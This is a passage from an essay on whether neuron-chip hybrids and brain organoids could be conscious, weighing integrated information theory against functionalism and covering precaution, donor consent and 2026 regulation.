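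Critics treat the grid as a reason to reject IIT. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, think it is a weaker objection. On their reading, the grid would have a single, unchanging experience of empty space, which is a very minimal kind of consciousness despite its huge Phi. Even so, IIT gives engineers no special reason to use neurons, because they could achieve a high Phi without tissue.

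### Do cultures have a phi above zero?

In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) argue that, of the theories they consider, only IIT allows for consciousness in DishBrain, which used flat cultures rather than organoids. They say the cultures have a phi above zero and could be conscious. They infer this phi from the neurons' firing rates, how the firing changed in response to the game, and the improvement in play, without calculating it. They rely mainly on the first version of IIT, from 2004.

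Firing rates are a poor guide to phi, because under IIT a silent neuron can contribute as much as an active one. Albantakis and colleagues simulated a network of five units with a capital Phi of 10.79. When one unit went quiet, Phi rose slightly. When they disabled that unit so that it could never become active, Phi fell to 3.31, although an electrode next to the unit would have recorded no firing in either case.

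Learning doesn't support the argument either, because a system in which signals travel only one way can reproduce the behaviour of any system with loops, yet always has a phi of zero. Montoya and Montoya also say that DishBrain's sensory and motor areas resemble a brain's. But researchers defined those areas by choosing which electrodes to stimulate and which to read, so the division may not exist in the tissue's wiring.

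Their conclusion is probably right anyway, because cultured neurons excite one another in loops and some group of them surely has a phi above zero, but it isn't very informative. Barrett and colleagues explain that under IIT all matter belongs to some conscious system, although most of these systems have almost no content. The plastic dish therefore contains such systems too. A more informative conclusion would address whether a large part of the culture forms one system, and how rich that system is.

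Lavazza and Massimini (2018), in *Cerebral organoids*, make a more cautious case for using IIT. They think it suits organoids because it allows for degrees of consciousness and doesn't require senses or behaviour, both of which an isolated organoid lacks. This is an advantage over theories that give no guidance about such tissue. But IIT is easy to apply to organoids only in principle, and that ease doesn't make it more likely to be true.

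### Why nobody can calculate it

Barrett and colleagues report that nobody has computed phi for a real physical system, and they argue that the formula has no definite value for a brain. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one, but at the scales researchers normally use to describe brains, the next state also depends on earlier ones. For example, two neurons may both be silent now but respond differently to the same input because one has just fired a long burst.

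The formula is also hard to apply because it assumes units with a limited number of distinct states, whereas a neuron's voltage varies continuously. It also requires a search through every possible choice of units, from molecules to whole patches of tissue, and every possible time step. Nobody has worked out how to do this.

Even a crude version would be impractical. Treating each of a CL1's 60 usable electrodes as a unit that is either on or off would give 2⁶⁰ possible states, more than a billion billion. A researcher would have to put the culture into each one and see what it did next.

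Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the perturbational complexity index. Barrett and colleagues insist on calling these proxies rather than approximations. An approximation has a limit on how wrong it can be, but no known mathematical link connects the index to a brain's phi. Existing proxies reflect at most two of the six properties that IIT considers essential to experience. In tests of several proxies on simple simulated systems, changing one setting often raised some and lowered others.

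So any claim about a hybrid's phi, including the claim that the tissue would have higher phi than the chip, extrapolates from networks of a few units. I put more weight on the general pattern than on any number. In the simulations, weakly connected parts repeatedly drop out of the integrated system, and existing hybrids have a very weak connection between tissue and chip.

### Where a functionalist would draw the line

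A functionalist can draw the boundary of a system around whatever parts jointly carry out the relevant function. When a software workspace joins several cultures, the software selects from the cultures' activity and broadcasts the result back to them. Neither the cultures nor the software could implement the workspace alone, so a functionalist could count tissue and software as one system.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* sketches a functionalist version of IIT, in which phi measures the integration of an abstract machine, regardless of the hardware that runs it. Simulated units in a computer could then count as much as neurons. This would remove the objection to conventional processors, but a weak interface would still be a problem, because the abstract machine would have the same bottleneck between its tissue and software parts.

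The functionalist boundary has its own problem because it can include too much. The culture affects the decoder, which affects the game, which in turn affects the culture, so the game may belong to the system too. A researcher who adjusts the settings between sessions also helps the system perform its task. Under IIT's exclusion rule, only one of several overlapping candidates can qualify, but functionalists have no agreed equivalent, so several overlapping systems might qualify at once.

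A biological naturalist could also object that the combined system is only partly alive. Life-support machines don't stop a patient from being conscious, but they perform none of the functions relevant to a theory of consciousness, whereas the program in this design does the selecting and broadcasting. If containing some living tissue were enough to make a whole system alive, a person and a laptop would together count as a living computer.

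IIT and functionalism therefore pick out different candidates for consciousness. IIT picks out part of the tissue, which has no workspace, while functionalism picks out the tissue plus the software, which has a workspace but is not the most integrated group. For both theories to pick out the same system, engineers would have to bring the software's functions inside the most integrated group, either by growing them in the tissue or by connecting the electronics so tightly that they join the group.

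### What happens to an organoid inside a brain

Researchers have already joined human organoids to a much larger system, a rat's brain. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* (Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the organoids grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. They connected with circuits in the rat's sensory cortex, and when researchers stimulated the human neurons with light, the rat's behaviour changed.

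Kataoka and colleagues divide the process into stages. At first, the organoid receives blood from the rat but isn't part of its neural circuits. If the organoid were conscious at this point, the rat's skull would contain two subjects. Later, the organoid becomes a working part of the rat's brain. Under IIT, only the combined brain would then be conscious. The organoid could contribute to what the rat experiences, but it would have no experience of its own.

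Nobody knows what would happen in between. One subject might disappear while the other expanded, or a new one might replace both. Kataoka and colleagues doubt that current organoids are conscious, so for now the puzzle is hypothetical.

The same reasoning applies to hybrids. If a chip and a culture became integrated enough, the hybrid would replace the culture as a candidate for consciousness. Until then, the chip supports the culture without forming a single system with it, as the rat's brain does with the organoid just after surgery.

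IIT uses "integrated" more strictly than biologists often do. The cerebellum works closely with the cortex, but IIT's defenders still place it outside the conscious part of the brain. A transplanted organoid might be outside too, even though it responds to the rat's senses and affects its behaviour. These interactions show that signals travel in both directions, but not that separating the organoid from the rat's brain would do as much damage as any other cut. The rat experiment is a useful comparison, but it isn't evidence that two subjects have merged.

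### What kind of connection would be enough

Under integrated information theory (IIT), connecting tissue to a chip doesn't automatically make them one system. *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the paper in which Tononi introduced IIT, describes "ports-in" and "ports-out" through which a conscious system exchanges signals with things outside it. The electrodes in a CL1 fit this description well. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presents a later version of the theory, adds that elements with only one-way connections to a system can influence it as background conditions but can't be part of it.

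A closed loop carries signals both ways, but that isn't enough to make tissue and chip one system. In a brain, signals travel from the cortex through deeper structures and back. Albantakis and colleagues think these loops matter for many mental functions but stay outside the conscious system, because cutting one does far less damage than cutting through the dense network in the cortex. The loop from a culture through a decoder, a game and an encoder back to the culture is similar, but with a much thinner connection.

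We can estimate how little information passes between tissue and chip in the navigation game. At each step the culture receives one of three smell readings, which is log₂ 3 or about 1.6 bits, plus one bit for whether its last move was good. Its activity affects the game only through a choice between three moves, which is also at most 1.6 bits. Since a step takes at least two seconds, each direction carries roughly one bit per second. Inside the culture, by contrast, a very large number of synapses can each pass on a signal within milliseconds.

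More bandwidth would mean many more electrodes, each recording from or stimulating only a few neurons. Nobody can say how many would be enough, but the standard is that a neuron near the interface should depend on the electronics about as much as a typical neuron depends on the far side of any other cut through the tissue.

Speed matters because in IIT the time step that counts is the one that gives the highest score. If neurons influence one another within hundredths of a second and the software takes two seconds to reply, the software has no influence at a time step that matches the neurons' pace. A longer time step would include the software's replies but blur most of the neurons' effects on one another. Engineers can fix slow replies more easily than limited bandwidth. DishBrain's software already read the neurons at about their own pace.

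The dependence also has to be mutual, so the chip must contain something for the tissue to integrate with. In the navigation game, the main thing that changes in the software is the agent's position on the grid. A better system would have many internal states that depended on the tissue and on one another from moment to moment. For IIT, it would also have to run on neuromorphic hardware, because even a fast connection to a conventional processor would only link the tissue to a collection of small, separate systems.

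Researchers could test whether tissue and chip depend on each other without calculating phi, by briefly blocking the connection between them and measuring how much the activity on each side changes. They could then block signals along a line through the tissue and compare the effects. Osaki and colleagues did something like the first step with two linked organoids, whose bursting depended on the fibres between them. But cultures on a chip keep firing when the game is off, so they don't depend on the software in the same way.

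A tighter interface would help with IIT and functionalism, but it would also make more of the conscious system electronic and less of it alive. A biological naturalist might accept a few artificial neurons among millions of living ones, but might not accept a system in which neuromorphic circuits did half the processing. An optimist who wants to satisfy every theory therefore has a reason to keep the electronics simple and let the tissue do as much as possible.

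### Fifteen cultures on a network

Only electronics connect HIVE's 15 cultures. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network of three closely connected pairs with weaker links between the pairs, which forms three systems under IIT. HIVE's cultures are much less closely connected than those pairs. A single system is even less likely if the signals all pass through a central computer. In another of the paper's examples, a network of six units in which one links all the others breaks up into a pair and four single units. Under IIT, HIVE therefore almost certainly contains at least 15 separate systems, and probably far more if each culture breaks up too.

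A functionalist could be more willing to see one system here, since groups of machines with separate roles outscored the best single machine. But a team of people with separate roles can also outperform its best member, and few of us conclude that the team has experiences of its own. Splitting a task into roles also doesn't require the competition and broadcast that a workspace needs, and each group may receive only the information for its own part.

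Engineers could bring two cultures closer to being one system by connecting them with thousands of dedicated links, each immediately passing one neuron's spikes to a neuron in the other culture. Living fibres already do this between the linked organoids in Tokyo, so growing tissue together is a more promising way to make one large system than adding more devices to a network.

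## What it would mean if such a system were conscious

Suppose growing tissue together produced one large system that was conscious according to every major theory. To know how to treat it, its owners would also need to know whether it was *sentient*, which usually means able to have experiences that feel good or bad. A system could be conscious without being sentient if, say, it experienced a faint flicker of light and neither liked nor disliked it.

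Sentience matters because most ethicists think it is enough to give a being *moral status*, which means that people have to take its interests into account for its own sake. *Beyond consciousness*, a review of organoid ethics by Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues, finds much less agreement about neutral experiences. Some philosophers think these have no moral weight, because nothing can go well or badly for a being that has only neutral experiences. Others think they matter a little.

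Even if every theory of consciousness implied that a hybrid was conscious, we still wouldn't know whether it could suffer. A workspace can broadcast neutral information, and a grid of logic gates with an enormous phi might experience nothing but empty space. Seth does try to explain why some experiences feel good or bad, and he traces these feelings to the regulation of a body.

Agency is one proposed ground for moral status that doesn't involve feelings. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd argues that if a hybrid acts in ways that contribute to its own welfare, people have some obligation not to stop it. A culture gains nothing by playing Pong, so it wouldn't qualify, but one that acted to get its glucose might. Kataoka and colleagues allow that DishBrain may in some sense know where the ball is and achieve a hit, but they think this is unlikely to have the value of human knowledge or achievement.

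Another proposed ground for protection is human origin. On this view, a hybrid made with human neurons would deserve more protection than one made with mouse neurons, even if the two worked identically. Critics call this speciesism. Kataoka and colleagues reply that the view is popular, and that public policy may have to take it into account whether or not it is right.

### How much evidence precaution needs

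In 2022, the philosopher Takuya Niikawa and colleagues proposed a way to proceed without knowing whether organoids are conscious. Under their proposal, if theories disagree about whether something is conscious, and wrongly treating it as unconscious would harm it, people should assume it is conscious and ask which experiences it could have.

Niikawa and colleagues think it is easier to work out what a conscious organoid would experience than whether an organoid is conscious, because neuroscientists know a lot about which stimuli and brain structures go with which experiences in people. A conscious organoid that responds to light might experience flashes and darkness, and one that resembled the brain's emotional circuits might have simple emotions. They don't offer this as evidence that organoids are conscious. They compare it to smelling vanilla from a closed box. If you already know that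 the box contains ice cream, you can tell the flavour from the smell, but otherwise the smell could come from a cake.

Even if a piece of neural tissue a few millimetres across is conscious, we may not be able to infer what it experiences from its structure. Researchers learned which structures go with which experiences by studying whole brains, and those links may not hold in something that small.

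Under this proposal, researchers would follow rules much like those for animal experiments. They would avoid using tissue that might suffer unless nothing else would do, use as little of it as possible, and give it no more capacity for suffering than the research needed. They could stop assuming that the tissue was conscious if this assumption seriously harmed others, such as patients waiting for treatments, but only if most theories implied that it was not conscious. A CL1 would probably meet the second condition today, but a hybrid that satisfied every theory could not, so its owners would have to treat it as conscious however great the burden on them.

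Croxford and Bayne set a stricter test, which amounts to reasonable suspicion. They want grounds for concern that supporters of rival theories could share, and they don't think it is enough for one permissive theory to imply that a system is conscious. Isolated organoids fail this test, but hybrids, which Croxford and Bayne set aside, might pass it.

The two tests differ partly over the word "possible". A flat culture could possibly be conscious in the sense that nobody can rule it out, but so could a thermostat. Precaution requires some evidence for the possibility. Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural organoids and the precautionary principle*, defend a graded version, in which protection increases with the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the possible harm. This seems the most workable of the three proposals for hybrids, because engineers will probably add the relevant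 features one at a time.

*Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022), two of whose four authors worked for Cortical Labs, argues against taking precautions without clear evidence of consciousness. It points out that restrictions on organoids could delay medical research and push scientists back to experimenting on animals, which are much more likely to suffer. It also compares even the most complex organoids to arthropods, such as insects and crabs, which have little or no legal protection in most countries.

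The point about animals is a good one for drug testing, where a culture may replace a mouse, but it doesn't carry over to computing. A culture that plays Doom replaces a chip, which raises no welfare concerns. The comparison with arthropods can also support the opposite conclusion. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), from the 2025 Asilomar Conference, puts the largest organoids at one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee has, and notes that scientists increasingly regard bees as potentially sentient.

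Huang, Luo and colleagues identify three problems for precaution in their 2026 critique, *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research*: the limits of judging organoids by their similarity to brains, the tension between demanding evidence and acting before it is available, and "ethics dumping", in which researchers move contested work to places with weaker rules. They recommend graded regulation that can change with the science, and more international coordination.

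All three problems are worse for hybrids. Adding electronics makes a system less like a brain, but it may add functions that some theories require. Ethics dumping is easier when people can rent neurons over the internet, because the customer and the neurons may be in different countries.

### Why a consciousness score would not settle it

It would be convenient to base protection on a measurement, and the perturbational complexity index seems suited to this because it gives every brain a single number. In one study of patients with brain injuries, those in a vegetative state scored below 0.31, those who were minimally conscious or just emerging from that state scored 0.32 to 0.49, and those who were fully conscious but almost completely paralysed scored 0.51 to 0.62. A regulator might want to give more protection to a hybrid that scored 0.4 than to one that scored 0.3.

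Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, thinks this would be a mistake, because consciousness doesn't come in degrees. An experience can be dim, blurred or simple, but there is either something it is like to have it or there isn't. Kreitmair argues that the moral status a being gets from consciousness depends on the content of its experiences. If one creature can experience only light or darkness and another can have a thousand different experiences, both are equally conscious, but Kreitmair thinks the death of the second would be the greater loss.

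A single number shows nothing about the content of an experience, and the brain activity that other theories emphasise doesn't show enough. Kreitmair concludes that we can't determine how much protection an organoid needs by measuring consciousness. People will have to make a value judgement about how great a risk of being wrong they are willing to accept.

Kreitmair is right about the score, but counting experiences seems no better a guide. A creature that could feel only agony would have a more urgent claim on our help than one that could see a thousand shades of blue. Kreitmair hesitates to give pleasure and pain special weight, partly because a pain may matter less to a being with no sense of time passing. That may be so, but it seems risky to rely on when deciding what to do to a being that can't tell us it is suffering.

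A hybrid's behaviour is also weak evidence of what it feels. Kreitmair compares an organoid that can act to an alien whose behaviour we don't know how to interpret. We do know what a hybrid's spikes stand for, but only because programmers chose what they would stand for. With a different decoder, the spikes that turn an agent to the left could print the words "please stop", and they would be no better evidence of distress.

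### Whether random pulses could hurt

The most obvious possible harm in existing hybrids is the burst of random stimulation that some cultures receive after a mistake. If a culture learns to avoid these bursts, perhaps they are unpleasant.

Avoidance alone is weak evidence, because bacteria also swim away from harmful chemicals. Researchers who study pain in crabs and insects also check whether the animal has receptors for tissue damage, brain regions that combine information from different senses, and a pathway between the two. They test whether painkillers change its response, and whether it will put up with something harmful to get a large enough reward. A flat culture has no damage receptors and no separate regions for them to connect to. "Surprise", in the free energy principle's technical sense, doesn't have to feel bad. Seth's account would also require the pulses to be involved in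 regulating a body, and they aren't.

A CL1 is therefore very unlikely to suffer when it makes a mistake. Engineers could still take an easy precaution by finding the weakest and shortest pulses that improve play and using only those. The DishBrain experiments don't show that the neurons needed pulses as long and strong as the ones they got.

Giving a culture control over its own glucose would be more worrying, because it would then have an internal condition to regulate. An assembloid in a robot body would be more worrying still, especially if it included tissue like the pain pathway that Pașca's group has already built. Engineers could leave that pathway out, but it would be harder to exclude everything that might feel bad. The stronger embodied theories require bodily regulation, so if Seth is right that good and bad feelings come from such regulation, a hybrid designed to satisfy every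 theory would probably be able to suffer.

### Whose interests would count

People who wanted to protect a conscious hybrid would also need to know which part of it was conscious. Under IIT, the conscious part would probably be some of the tissue, while a functionalist might count the tissue and the software together as one conscious system.

What counts as harm would depend on whether the conscious system is the tissue alone or also includes the software. If only the tissue is conscious, its owners can delete the game and rewrite the decoder without harming anyone, as long as the neurons are comfortable. If the conscious system includes the software, a major update might change the subject or even end it while every cell stayed healthy. It is also unclear whether replacing worn-out neurons with a fresh culture, connected to the same software, would preserve the same individual or create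 a new one.

The number of conscious subjects is uncertain too. HIVE might contain one, 15 or thousands, so a rule to use as few conscious systems as possible is hard to apply to it.

In a commentary published alongside the one by Kagan, Duc and colleagues, Alice Chinaia and Andrea Lavazza propose a simpler rule. They think that any hybrid made with a conscious organoid has at least the organoid's moral status, as long as the organoid keeps its key features. This doesn't establish that the whole hybrid is the subject, because a person with a pacemaker doesn't pass on moral status to the pacemaker. But it works well as a rule of caution, since connecting tissue to a machine should never reduce the protection the tissue already had.

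### What cell donors agree to

Every human neuron in a hybrid descends from donated cells. Many donors give *broad consent*, which allows researchers to use their cells in a wide range of future studies. Stem cell lines can last for decades, so neurons grown from a skin sample given for medical research could, without the donor's knowledge, be used in a machine that plays video games.

In *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*, Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) argue that broad consent is not enough for brain organoids. They discuss a small Dutch interview study in which many people were willing to donate cells if given enough information, but moral concerns emerged when the interviewers raised the possibility of consciousness. Kataoka and colleagues want researchers to ask for consent to each project and explain what is uncertain about it. This is practical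 for new donors, but they acknowledge that it would be unrealistic to go back and ask for cell lines already on the market.

Donors may have further reasons to object if organoids are used for computing. According to the 2025 Asilomar Conference, some may object to human-machine hybrids on religious or moral grounds, or feel that computing is beneath the dignity of human brain tissue. Others worry that an organoid could contain a donor's memories. This fear has no scientific basis, because the stem cells come from skin or blood and the neurons form afterwards, but it might still affect people's willingness to donate.

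Donors usually give up ownership of their cells and receive no share of any profit. Some ethicists defend this for medical research because patients benefit from the results, though others would give those donors early access to new treatments. It is harder to defend when a company sells the neurons as computer hardware, and Kataoka and colleagues suggest that donors could be paid for non-medical uses. Payment might make the exchange fairer, but it would encourage people to donate without thinking much about what the cells might become.

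Even perfect consent from the donor would not settle whether the research is ethical if the tissue could suffer. People can accept risks to themselves, but a donor has no right to accept suffering on behalf of someone else, which a conscious hybrid would be. Kataoka and colleagues compare this to experiments that put human cells into animals, where the donor's permission doesn't excuse cruelty to the animal. They warn against using consent to "ethics-wash" controversial research.

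### The rules at the end of 2026

The most influential guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Kataoka and colleagues report that the 2021 edition places current organoid research in Category 1A, which is exempt from specialised scientific and ethical review. The report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference differs slightly, saying that the research must be reported but that review is not mandatory, however complex the organoid. The guidelines do mention problems that could arise from keeping organoids alive for a long time and joining them together.

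The German National Academy of Sciences and the US National Academies similarly concluded that existing rules are adequate for now, but that more complex organoids may need closer oversight. Germany's constitution protects scientific freedom, and Kataoka and colleagues note that protecting the welfare of organoids there might therefore require an amendment.

Complexity is a sensible trigger for concern about isolated tissue, but it works poorly for hybrids, because a small culture that had to keep itself fed might be more likely to suffer than a much larger organoid with nothing to regulate.

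In the United States, separate committees review research on human subjects and on animals. In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025), Greely says organoids fall between them because "they're neither". In Undark, he imagines joining 20 organoids into an assembloid, which could be about the size of a mouse's brain. Scientists may cause mice pain only under regulation, but nobody would be responsible for regulating the assembloid.

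Greely and Pașca held a meeting on this gap in November 2025 at Asilomar in California, where scientists had met 50 years earlier to consider the safety of genetic engineering. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* reports that more than 70 people attended, including scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists. The attendees agreed on the need for continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates ethical problems. They generally preferred guidance to binding rules but didn't settle who should provide it. One working group pointed out that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on.

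The conference report, published in September 2026, recommends spending two to three years on draft guidelines and a monitoring system. The guidelines would cover consent, transplants into animals, possible misuse, communication and the move to clinical treatments. The report leaves the question of which features should count as warning signs of sentience largely to a parallel academic discussion. It also treats the moral status of a sophisticated organoid-machine hybrid as a mostly theoretical question for now.

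Britain moved a little further towards oversight in 2026. In May, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* explained that the Human Tissue Act 2004 doesn't cover material grown from human cells outside the body, so no existing regulator is clearly responsible for it. The Council found that organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate sentience, and called new legislation premature. In its announcement, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) asked for best-practice guidance, a review of donor consent and a central system for logging research. By July, researchers, funders and professional bodies had agreed to form an alliance to write the guidance, coordinated by the Council (British Neuroscience Association [BNA], 2026). A group from the Asia-Pacific region, including Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, issued its own recommendations in *Ethics and Regulation of Human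 Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026).

These documents don't fit commercial hybrids very well, because they are mainly about organoids in research, and the neurons in a CL1 are a flat culture in a commercial product. A university scientist may have to describe an experiment to a committee before starting it, while a private customer who rents a culture for a week may not have to ask anyone except the company.

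### What the theories could learn

A hybrid that every theory counted as conscious would be the easiest case for ethics. If the theories state sufficient conditions and even one of them is right, the hybrid is conscious, so people could decide to protect it without first choosing between the theories. It would be nearly useless for finding out which theory is right, because they would all imply the same thing about it.

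Probability theory makes this precise. Let *E* be convincing evidence that a system is conscious, and let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be two rival theories. The evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

*P*(*T*₁ | *E*) / *P*(*T*₂ | *E*) = [*P*(*T*₁) / *P*(*T*₂)] × [*P*(*E* | *T*₁) / *P*(*E* | *T*₂)]

The last fraction compares how probable the evidence is under each theory. If both theories count the system as conscious, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. If the evidence has a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, the fraction is 9, and even odds become nine to one.

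So the useful systems are partial hybrids on which the theories disagree:

| Partial hybrid | Theories that count it as conscious | Theories that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Large, densely connected tissue with no senses and no task | IIT; the most permissive biological naturalism | Recurrent processing, global workspace, higher-order and embodied theories |
| Tissue with several stages of visual processing and feedback between them, but no workspace | Recurrent processing theory | Global workspace theory |
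| Several cultures joined by a workspace that runs on an ordinary computer | Global workspace theory, as a functionalist reads it | IIT, for the system as a whole; most biological naturalism |

Researchers could make two of these systems that differ in just one respect, which they can't do with brains. For example, they could grow two batches of the same tissue, give only one feedback between its visual stages, and compare the results.

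*E* is hard to get. When researchers test theories on people, they can ask the volunteers what they saw. The COGITATE consortium compared IIT with the neural version of global workspace theory this way, and reported in 2023 that important predictions of both had failed. A partial hybrid can't tell anyone what it saw, and using one of the rival theories to decide whether it is conscious would be circular.

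Researchers could instead look for abilities that people have only when they are conscious of a stimulus. If tissue with feedback had such an ability and otherwise identical tissue without it did not, that would be only weak evidence for recurrent processing theory, because a critic could say that feedback provides the ability without the experience.

Another option is to graft the tissue into a person who can report its effects. If surgeons could one day repair a patient's damaged colour area this way, the patient could say whether they saw colour again, and researchers could compare grafts with different wiring. Kataoka and colleagues think organoids should not be transplanted into people soon, because the risks include tumours and seizures. Such a graft would also not show whether the tissue could have any experience on its own.

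Learning that the full hybrid was not conscious would be far more informative than learning that it was. If it met every theory's conditions and still had no experience, those conditions would not be sufficient for consciousness, even together. But a negative result would be even harder to establish than a positive one, because a system that shows no sign of consciousness may have no way of showing it.

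### What it would not show about silicon

A conscious hybrid would not show that computers could be conscious too. The hybrid would contain living human neurons, so a biological naturalist could have expected it to be conscious, and a functionalist could have expected the same because of what the system does. They disagree about whether a system that did the same things without neurons would be conscious, which a hybrid can't settle.

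A conscious hybrid would still defeat some objections to conscious machines. It would show that people can build a conscious being, and that such a being needs neither parents nor a childhood. It would be less effective against the view that consciousness requires an evolutionary history, because human neurons carry such a history in their genes.

If a hybrid with an electronic workspace were judged conscious, and there were good evidence that the tissue alone was unconscious, this would suggest that electronics can be part of the physical basis of consciousness rather than just carrying signals to it. Even so, the electronics might do so only in combination with living cells.

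The most direct test would be to replace the neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. No living tissue would be left at the end, and biological naturalists would expect the experience to have disappeared at some point, suddenly or gradually. But the system's behaviour would stay the same throughout, so if it could talk, it would describe its experiences in the same words whether or not it still had any.
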